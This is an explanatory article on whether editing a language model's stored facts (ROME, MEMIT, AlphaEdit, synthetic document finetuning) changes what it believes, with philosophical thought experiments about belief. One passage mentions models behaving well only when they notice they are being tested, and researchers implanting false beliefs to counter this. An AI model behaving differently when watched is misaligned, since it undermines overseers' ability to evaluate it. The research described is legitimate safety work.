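# Do edits to a language model's stored facts change what it believes?

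## How a language model stores facts and what an edit changes

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the practice of changing the factual claims a trained language model produces without retraining it from scratch. In the best-known example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) rewrote a small part of the internal numbers of GPT-J, an openly available model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A person who had learned this new fact would say that a visitor to the tower should fly to Rome, and the edited model appears to apply the fact as well as that person would. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, it produced text that placed the tower in Rome.

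Further tests gave mixed results. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edited model that answers "How can I get to the Eiffel Tower?" with directions that lead past the Colosseum. But the edit worked only when the words "Eiffel Tower" appeared in the prompt. When asked about Paris instead, the model still placed the tower there. These results leave open whether the model believes that the tower is in Rome or has only learned a new way to finish sentences that contain the tower's name.

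### Tokens, weights and activations

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To answer a question, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a probable first token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is a probable second one.

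The predictions come from a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in successive layers. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model; large models have hundreds of billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text. In a transformer, the most common type of network, each token passes through its own column of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on one token at a time.

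A language model learns facts during pretraining, when it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. For example, a model that learns to finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" picks up a fact about literature. Researchers write such facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). A factual association is the learned link that leads the model to produce the object when given the subject and the relation.

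It is less clear where in the network an association is stored. Meng and colleagues found evidence that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall it when the network processes the last token of the subject's name. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, later trained new facts into three models at one location at a time, with 160 candidate locations in LLaMA3-8B alone. The edits succeeded almost perfectly at nearly every location. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the old fact was stored there. The old association could also survive elsewhere after the edit, which would fit a model that places the same tower in two cities.

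### Ways of editing a fact

An edit is a deliberate change, by any method, meant to make a model treat a chosen statement as fact. In experiments the statement is usually false, so that researchers can distinguish the edit's effect from what the model had already learned. An implanted fact is a statement that an edit has put into the model.

Locate-then-edit methods identify the weights that seem to hold an association and rewrite only those. ROME, the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, changes one weight matrix in one layer. Its successor MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, which allows thousands of edits, and the more recent AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect the model's other knowledge. All three require short facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had to break longer stories into single-sentence claims to implant them with AlphaEdit.

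Finetuning on the statement continues ordinary training, with the new fact as the training example. Editing researchers long treated this as a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues traced much of this weakness to the training procedure. Earlier studies had trained on one fact until the model memorised it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. When the team instead trained on the whole set of facts repeatedly, as is normal in other finetuning, the success rate of one finetuning method on LLaMA-3-8B rose from 75.3% to 99.7%.

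Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all present the statement as true. The new fact therefore appears in much the same form as the old ones did in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF often implanted facts that behaved like ordinary knowledge, while AlphaEdit and prompting did not. But even SDF had trouble with statements that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

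A researcher can also put the statement in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, and that the effect ends when the statement is removed from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an unmodified model answered in line with a false fact from the prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. They then finetuned the model on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its own fact in a marked part of the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in this training, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning where it came from rose from 9% to 86%. This method is a hybrid because finetuning changes the weights so that the model generally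 accepts whatever is in the marked part, while the prompt still supplies the fact.

The last option is to keep new facts outside the model and have a retrieval system fetch the relevant one when a question calls for it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a simple system of this type outperformed every method that changes the model's weights, but gave slower answers. Such a system may be enough for someone who only needs current answers, but using one has little bearing on whether edits change what a model believes, since the old association remains unchanged in the weights.

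### What the standard scores measure

Researchers judge edits mainly by four scores. Each is the share of test questions on which the edited model gives the required answer.

| Score | What it tests | Test question after the Rome edit | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (or reliability) | The prompt used for the edit | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome |
| Paraphrase generalization | The same question in other words | "Where would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
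| Locality (or specificity) | Facts that the edit should leave alone | "In which city is the Champ de Mars?" | Paris |
| Portability | Consequences of the new fact | "What language do most people speak in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" | Italian |

The portability question in the table is a multi-hop question, which the model can answer only by combining the edited fact with another one. Portability tests also cover other names for the subject and relations asked in reverse. Ren and colleagues note that many studies leave out this score, which makes the methods look better. When they used AlphaEdit to apply a full test set of edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 69.49% on reliability and 8.58% on portability. The question about the flight falls somewhere between generalization and portability. Meng and colleagues count knowing that a visit requires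 travel to Rome as generalization, though it takes a small inference.

Locality is also hard to test when a neighbouring fact is closely tied to the edited one, as with the Champ de Mars, the park at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. In the rating guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), a passage earns the top mark for agreement with old facts by keeping the park in Paris, "near the Eiffel Tower (Paris)". The passage preserves the neighbouring fact but undoes the edit in the same sentence, and a score on this criterion alone does not show that the edit was undone. It is also unclear what a better answer would be. If the tower is in Rome, the park in Paris might have an empty space at one end, or the tower might never have stood there. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that even simple edits often leave their consequences undetermined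 in this way, so a test has no single right answer to score against.

### Teacher forcing

Studies of editing methods have often reported efficacy above 95%. Part of that success comes from scoring the edits with teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin explain this as a training technique in which the model predicts each token of a text from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own guesses. This is sensible in training, but editing researchers also used it in testing, where it shows the model part of the correct answer.

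Teacher forcing can inflate an edit's score, as a test item from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The edit is supposed to make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. Suppose each name is one token. In ordinary use the model must produce "Horacio" by itself, and if it starts with a different name, it continues from that wrong start. Under teacher forcing, the scoring program appends the correct answer to the question and runs the network over the whole text in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The model's input at the second position therefore includes "Horacio" whatever it predicted at the first, which makes "Coppola" much easier to predict. If the score counts matching tokens, the model can get half credit for an answer it would never have given.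 A one-token answer has no earlier tokens to supply, so the inflation affects only longer answers.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured editing efficacy on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with and without teacher forcing. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96.16% with teacher forcing and 78.00% without it. Even the unedited model scored 45.74% with teacher forcing and 18.10% without it.

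Teacher forcing probably inflates editing scores less than another scoring convention, which cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. With more realistic scoring, Yang, Sun and colleagues found an average success rate of 38.5% for six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong. They then changed one element of the scoring at a time on a second model, Llama-3-8B. Replacing teacher forcing with ordinary generation lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7% when the prompt held only the question, and from 93.0% to 85.1% when task instructions came first. Letting the model write until it stopped on its own, instead of cutting its answer off, lowered ROME's score far more, from 95.4% to 47.8% with only the question in the prompt.

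In that extra space, one model correctly named "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize but failed to stop, repeating the name again and again. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but then garbled the fact by adding that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of the drop therefore reflects clumsy output rather than a missing association, and 38.5% may understate how often the new association took hold. It is still the relevant figure for someone who has to use the edited model.

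### Association and belief

Better scoring shows more accurately whether an edited model gives the new answer, but that is still a narrow result. Hase and colleagues say that in practice editing changes a model's output for one prompt, whereas the field's stated aim is a model whose knowledge stays logically consistent after the edit.

As a working distinction, a model stores an association if the subject and relation reliably lead it to produce the object. It believes the resulting statement to the extent that it also reasons from it, keeps to it under challenge and stops relying on whatever it rules out. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is enough for belief. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this dispute by using "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the statement. Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree, which they call belief depth,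 and also test whether the model's activations represent an implanted fact in the way they represent statements the model treats as true.

How deep an edit must go depends on its purpose. Hase and colleagues list the usual applications as keeping models up to date, correcting single mistakes and removing sensitive information. If a model names last year's prime minister, a new association is enough to correct its answer to the most common question, though not to the questions that depend on it. Safety testing requires a deeper edit. A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, and Sutradhar and Roger describe one remedy, which is to make it believe something false, such as that no test is under way, and watch what it does. If the model recites the false statement but still acts on the true one, the test reveals nothing about how it would behave if the false statement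 were true. Researchers also implant beliefs to build "model organisms", models with a known peculiarity, for trying out detection methods.

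## Two thought experiments about writing a belief into a mind

Philosophers argued about edited beliefs decades before anyone could edit a language model. In two well-known thought experiments, a person answers one question as a believer would but cannot answer follow-up questions. The cases help show how a belief differs from a stored answer, and why philosophers disagree about the difference.

### The brother in Cleveland

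In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined the idea that a brain stores its owner's beliefs as sentences in an internal code. If it did, a scientist who had cracked the code could read a person's beliefs and ought to be able to write new ones. Dennett imagined such a scientist, a "neurocryptographer", rewiring the brain of a man named Tom to insert the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." The scientist can rewire Tom's brain as extensively and delicately as they like.

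Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. In the version Dennett reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms* (1978), what happens next depends on whether the rewiring has damaged Tom's basic rationality. If his rationality is intact, Tom is startled by his own words and takes them back, because he has no older brother. If it is damaged, he says he doesn't know the name, denies all knowledge of the brother when pressed, and makes statements such as "I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland."

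Dennett argued that Tom has not acquired a new belief in either case. The rational Tom drops the sentence as soon as he thinks about it. The damaged Tom keeps saying it, but he also asserts its contradiction, and nothing else he says about his family changes. Dennett compared such sentences to the effects of a tumour that makes a patient agree to things.

A footnote crediting Joan Straumanis adds another possibility, that Tom might unconsciously make up further beliefs to protect the inserted one. Dennett described this outcome more fully in a later retelling, Big Think's *Why We Can't Think Outside the Belief Box*, where the scientist is a neurosurgeon. The patient says that the brother is named Alfonso, drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, invent details in this way. The surgeon's patient may well end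 up believing that he has a brother, but he will also have many other new beliefs that the surgeon never wrote. Dennett left open the possibility of implanting a belief, but concluded that nobody can implant just one, since a new belief has to come with others that fit it, perhaps indefinitely many.

Tom's inability to name the brother is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe he has one. A man who had just learned from his late father's letters that he had an older brother in Cleveland might not know the name either. But he would stop calling himself an only child, he could say how he found out, and he would probably want to know more. Tom's sentence looks unlike a belief mainly because it leaves his old beliefs about his family unchanged. Similarly, if an edited language model keeps relying on the old fact, that is much stronger evidence against a change in belief than its failure to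 supply details that nobody gave it.

Dennett also gave an example from his own memory, a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* that had stuck with him: "Balzac was married in Berditchev". If someone had offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, he would have answered "Berditchev", yet he denied that this was one of his beliefs. An efficacy test would have counted his answer as a success. The example is not clear-cut, because Dennett also thought the line was probably true, but it does show that someone can have an answer ready without having made up his mind about it.

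### Mrs. T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1983) described Mrs. T, a woman who had worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story of the assassination and explained its political effects. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot recent events, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually what a president does and who George Washington was.

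Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer, "McKinley was assassinated." But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, or whether an assassinated person dies. She no longer remembered what dying is, and could not say whether she had died herself. When the conversation returned to McKinley, she again said that he had been assassinated.

Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all of them said no. He used their answer against theories that identify a stored sentence by its causal potential, meaning what it would do in combination with other sentences. On such a theory, two people who store "All men are mortal" have the same belief if each would infer that Socrates was mortal on learning that he was a man, even if only one of them has heard of Socrates. Stich supposed that Mrs. T's illness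 had erased her other memories and left the McKinley sentence untouched. The sentence would then have the same causal potential as before, because if her other memories came back, she would again infer that McKinley was dead. The theory implies that she still believes he was assassinated, which Stich took to be plainly wrong.

Unlike in Tom's case, nobody tampered with Mrs. T's stored sentence, which had once been an ordinary belief. If Stich is right, it stopped being one because of what else she lost. We then couldn't tell whether she believed the sentence by examining it alone, or whether a model believes a new fact by examining only the weights that an edit has rewritten.

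The evidence for Stich's verdict is his informal survey of the people around him, and he warned that such judgments shift with how one asks the question. Hewson also found experimentally that people's everyday judgments about belief favour a narrow account, which contradicts part of Stich's broader theory. That result does not settle what to say about Mrs. T, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on Stich's survey.

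### The argument from connections

Together, the two cases support an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. To believe a statement is to understand it and take it to be true.
2. Nobody understands a statement and takes it to be true without being able to draw some of its obvious consequences and notice some of the things that conflict with it.
3. Drawing consequences and noticing conflicts both depend on other beliefs to which the statement is connected.
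4. A state that produces one sentence in answer to one question, and does nothing else, has no such connections.
5. Such a state is therefore not a belief.

Mrs. T cannot infer that McKinley is dead. The damaged Tom fails to notice that an only child has no brother. Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which depends on what a belief is.

### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that believing something involves having an internal representation of it, such as a sentence in a mental code, that plays the right role in thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), the representation must be in use or ready for use, for example in drawing inferences and making plans. A belief can therefore be poorly connected at the moment. Some representationalists treat beliefs as separate stored items, and on their view one belief can in principle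 be present without the others.

Representationalists of this type have good answers to both cases. They can accept that a few connections, such as definitions, help to fix what a sentence means. Mrs. T has forgotten what an assassination is, so they can agree that she no longer believes McKinley was assassinated without accepting that every belief needs a large network. Tom still knows what a brother is, so they can say that the rational Tom believed he had a brother for a few seconds and then gave up the belief for a good reason. Dennett himself, in another essay in *Brainstorms*, wrote of a "temporary misapprehension" under which Tom might do something rash. A state that can lead to a rash act has at least some of the effects of a belief.

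They can also point out that working out the consequences of a new belief takes effort. If a person's beliefs were stored like a map, moving a mountain would change its distance from every town at once. If they are stored like sentences, changing one leaves the rest as they were until the person makes the necessary inferences. A new belief may therefore be real even if the person has not yet worked out what it implies for their other beliefs. The rival view, holism, makes the content of each belief depend on many others. Shakespeare and a modern doctor both believe that blood is red, but a holist has trouble explaining how they could believe even roughly the same thing, because their other beliefs about blood differ so much.

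A representationalist would say that whether a state that yields one answer and nothing else is a belief depends on the mechanism. There is no belief if the question merely triggers a string of words, but there may be one if something is blocking the use of a stored representation that reasoning could otherwise use. Both mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a representationalist has to look inside to tell them apart.

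Dispositionalists care less about what is inside a mind. For them, to believe a statement is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. A believer tends to agree with the statement, be surprised if it turns out false, accept its consequences when someone points them out, and rely on it when making plans. Liberal dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as feeling surprise without showing it. If an alien moved to the United States and behaved in every way like a competent tax lawyer, a dispositionalist could say that the alien believed the filing deadline was in April without knowing whether it had a brain. On this view, a state that yields one answer gives its owner at most a small part of what a believer has, because it provides only one of many dispositions.

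Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask which beliefs and desires an observer would have to attribute to make sense of it. Dennett is a leading defender of this view. If a woman boards up her windows, buys supplies and makes certain phone calls, the assumption that she expects a hurricane explains all of it. But assuming that the damaged Tom believes he has a brother explains only one sentence and leads to wrong predictions about nearly everything else he says on the subject, so an interpretationist would not attribute the belief. In less extreme cases, two interpretations may fit someone's behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

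### Fragmented belief

Another objection to the argument is that people also fail to connect their own beliefs. Someone may know that a colleague has moved to Rome and still walk to her old office to ask her a question. Philosophers who defend fragmented belief explain this by dividing a person's beliefs into partly separate groups, which guide the person in different situations. In the map comparison, the person has several conflicting maps and uses one at a time. This accounts for inconsistent beliefs, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as drawbacks that the maps repeat some of the same information and that something has to relate them.

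If ordinary people believe things in this way, it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency of Tom or a language model. Dennett partly agreed. He allowed a little inconsistency and thought only large-scale illogicality disqualified someone as a believer.

But even a fragment contains connected beliefs. The person walking to the old office is also relying on beliefs about which floor it is on and when the colleague is usually there. Tom's sentence has no such beliefs connected to it. Fragmentation could explain why the edited model gave directions to the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still placed the tower in Paris when asked about Paris. Each answer could come from a group of connected beliefs that the model uses for one type of question. But fragmentation cannot explain how a state that produces a single sentence and supports no others would be a belief.

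### How many connections are enough

A belief can have very few connections to other beliefs. A person with no training in chemistry can believe that boron is a chemical element while knowing almost nothing else about it. That person still knows enough to rule out, for instance, that boron is a city, and to suspect that a chemist could say more.

Other cases are less clear. Stich's eight-year-old son could say that E = mc², but Stich doubted that the boy had the belief he would express with the same words if he later became a scientist. To acquire that belief, he would mainly need to add many related beliefs to the one he already had. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they may keep living with the supposed impostor and hardly look for the missing relative. Some philosophers deny that such delusions are beliefs, some argue that they are, and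 others place them in between.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treated belief as a way of ruling out possibilities, offered a way to describe the cases in between. A small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" before understanding what doctors do. She can rule out some of the situations in which her father is not a doctor, but not all of them, and so she "half" believes the statement. As she learns more, she can rule out more of them. Likewise, an edited model might rule out Paris when it plans a visit to the Eiffel Tower, yet still include the tower when it lists the sights of Paris.

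The kind of connection matters more than the count. A hundred invented details about Alfonso would not help if Tom still called himself an only child. These cases don't establish a fixed threshold for belief, and it is more useful to ask which consequences someone draws, and in which situations. Belief depth in this sense differs from credence, which measures how confident someone is. Someone can be only 75% sure that a restaurant is open and still use that belief in every relevant plan, while Mrs. T might repeat her sentence with complete confidence and not draw its consequences.

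### Four criteria for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn these philosophical ideas into requirements for language models, but leave open whether any model meets them. They argue for looking inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether bets would motivate a model. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter all of a model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

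**Accuracy** means that the representation should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. An obvious test is to train a probe on uncontroversial facts and check it on others, but high scores can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on some other negations. An implanted fact is usually false, so accuracy cannot be a requirement for that fact itself. Researchers would first have to show that a probe works on ordinary facts and then see whether it classes the implanted fact with the true statements.

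**Coherence** requires the model's apparent beliefs to be reasonably consistent with one another, to stay the same when a statement is rephrased, and to extend to combinations of statements. If the probe outputs credences, those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" should add up to about 1. The credence for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome and Proust was French" should not be higher than the credence for either half. Researchers can run these tests without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences for the two should still add up to about 1. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because other properties of statements can be just as consistent. The probe might have found what most Westerners believe, for example.

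**Uniformity** means that the same representation should work across subjects. To test it, researchers could train a probe on statements about numbers and plants and apply it to statements about cities. For an edited model, the training statements should be unrelated to the edit, so that the probe cannot learn to recognise the new fact. Current models may not fully meet this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern of activations that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity partly as a practical requirement, since researchers would struggle to find a representation that changed with every subject, even if the model tracked the truth.

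**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. Dennett's paper describes research that found nerve signals in locusts that accurately recorded the position of the wings. Replacing these signals with random ones did not disturb the insects' flight, so the locusts apparently made no use of the information. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test on language models. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the activations that seemed to represent its truth, and checked whether the answer changed. After the Rome edit, a researcher could push the representation of the new fact from true towards false and see whether the model's travel directions lead back to Paris. If they do not, the result is hard to interpret, because the researcher may have altered the wrong representation.

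These criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what stability over time to require, but Dennett treated an implanted belief's survival as central. He wrote in *Brainstorms* that such beliefs would last only if they could "win contests against conflicting claims in evidential showdowns". Persistence alone would not be enough, because he regarded a conviction that no evidence could affect as an obsession. He suggested that finding out whether someone holds an implanted belief rationally may require trying to shake it.

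## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by changing one weight matrix

Like the rewiring in Dennett's story, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) alters a fact directly, without giving the model anything to read. Meng and colleagues designed it to test a claim about where models store facts. If the tower's location depends on particular weights, rewriting those weights should make the model place the tower in Rome and change little else. Later locate-then-edit methods build on ROME's equation, which also shows why the edited model can answer Rome to some prompts and still answer Paris to others.

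### Finding a fact with causal tracing

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues hid the subject from the model and looked for internal states that could bring the right answer back. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs one prompt through the network three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
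2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before these reach the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activations from the clean run. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

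If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored activations carried information the model uses to answer. Repeating the last run for every token and layer maps where that information is.

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already predicted correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations helped at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model is about to output its answer there. It also helped much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single state at that token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

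Feed-forward modules seemed to account for most of the effect at this earlier site. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. But the researchers had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at once to see this, because restoring one module's output generally had a negligible effect. The decisive token also varied between facts. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi", not the last word of the name.

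Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties, and that attention in later layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

### A layer as a memory

A feed-forward module has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming activations into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another list, the value v = Wk, which the network adds to its representation of the token. At the end of a subject's name, the key identifies the subject and the value describes it. W can therefore act as a memory that returns the Eiffel Tower's properties when multiplied by the Eiffel Tower's key.

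The module does this before the network processes the words that indicate which fact is needed. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the word "Tower" comes before any sign that the sentence is about location. *But is it really in Rome?* points out that the layers must therefore supply many facts about the tower at once, and attention later selects the relevant one.

To make the edit, ROME needs a key for the tower, k∗, and a value that leads to "Rome", v∗. It computes k∗ by putting each of 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v∗ by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the module's output by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after the editing prompt. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", which helps ensure that the model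 still identifies it as a tower.

### Deriving the change

ROME now has to change W so that it returns v∗ for k∗ and disturbs other subjects as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys already in the memory, and let the columns of V be their values. The old matrix W fits these pairs as closely as possible, meaning that it minimises the sum of squared errors ‖WK − V‖². ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that

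minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗.

The solution takes four steps. The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, and C⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by C.

1. Because W minimises the error on the old pairs, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. The new matrix must also meet the condition Ŵk∗ = v∗. The standard way to include a condition is to add an unknown vector Λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.
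3. Write C for KKᵀ, which summarises how the old keys are distributed. Subtracting the equation in step 1 from the one in step 2 leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into Ŵk∗ = v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The old values V no longer appear in the formula, so ROME needs only C, which it estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is a column of numbers, Λ, multiplied by a row of numbers, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the method's name.

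The formula also predicts what happens to every other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v∗ − Wk∗), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is the change from the tower's old value to its new one. For any key k, the edit adds s(k) times this difference to the value the matrix returns. The factor s(k) is 1 for the tower's own key, and any key for which it is 0 keeps its old value.

A toy memory with two-number keys shows how this works. The first number of each value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (1, 1). The matrix W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so both keys return (1, 0), which means Paris. The edit should make the tower's key return v∗ = (0, 1), which means Rome.

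The two keys give C the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying C⁻¹ by the tower's key gives (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with the tower's key is 1, so Λ is the new value minus the old one, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change therefore has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new matrix Ŵ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

| Subject | Key | Before the edit | After ROME's change | After a change that ignores C |
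|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
| Louvre | (1, 1) | (1, 0), Paris | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome |

The last column shows what C contributes. The two keys overlap, so a change based only on the tower's key would move the Louvre to Rome as well. With two-number keys, C can protect only one other subject, and a third subject with the key (0, 1) would change from (0, 0) to (1, −1). A real layer has far longer keys but also far more subjects, so ROME can keep the total disturbance small but not eliminate it.

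### Knowing a fact and saying it

Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a sentence on their project page, and treat generalization and specificity as the signs of knowledge. Their test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. An edit passes if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one, even if the model would still produce something else.

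The results below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The last column gives the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true answer remained more probable than the implanted one.

| Method | Editing prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
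| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All three methods produced the new answer on the editing prompt, so that score alone cannot show whether the model knows the new fact or only repeats it. Ordinary finetuning often gave the new answer for the wrong subjects too, and limiting its weight changes made it much worse at giving the new answer when the prompt was paraphrased. Only ROME did well on both paraphrased prompts and prompts about other subjects.

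Longer texts showed a similar difference. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model wrote about his work with a fellow physician and credited him with the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as the unedited model had. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated by ROME and by limited finetuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

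The researchers also edited attention near the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. The edited model often gave the new answer to the prompt used for the edit but failed completely on paraphrases. The comparison is good evidence that an edit at the subject's name does more than attach a word to the end of a sentence.

CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's exact name, so the edited key is available in each one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that edits mainly tie the last token of that name to the target word, because edited models often gave the new answer even to negated questions. CounterFact results therefore show that the new fact survives changes to the rest of the sentence, but they provide little evidence about prompts that call for the fact without naming the subject.

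### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME changes one fact at a time, and *But is it really in Rome?* reports that the model's performance suffers after about ten edits. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), calculates a batch of edits together and can handle about a hundred times as many as earlier methods.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write MEMIT's goal as a compromise. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ those that should stay the same, and Δ the change to W. MEMIT then minimises

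‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

ROME requires an exact match to the new value, whereas MEMIT allows a small error if that preserves enough old values. MEMIT changes the weight matrix W by Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Researchers typically estimate K₀ by sampling 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a rule that the change must leave the outputs for the protected keys unchanged (ΔK₀ = 0). In the toy memory, if the Louvre is the only protected subject, each row of the change must be a multiple of (1, −1), because only such rows give 0 when multiplied by the Louvre's key, (1, 1). ROME's change already has this form. If the key (0, 1) were also protected, no change would be possible.

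Real layers have more room for an edit because the sampled keys hardly vary in some directions. AlphaEdit finds these directions and builds a matrix P that removes every other part of a proposed change Δ, then applies ΔP instead. The protection is approximate because the method treats very small variation as zero.

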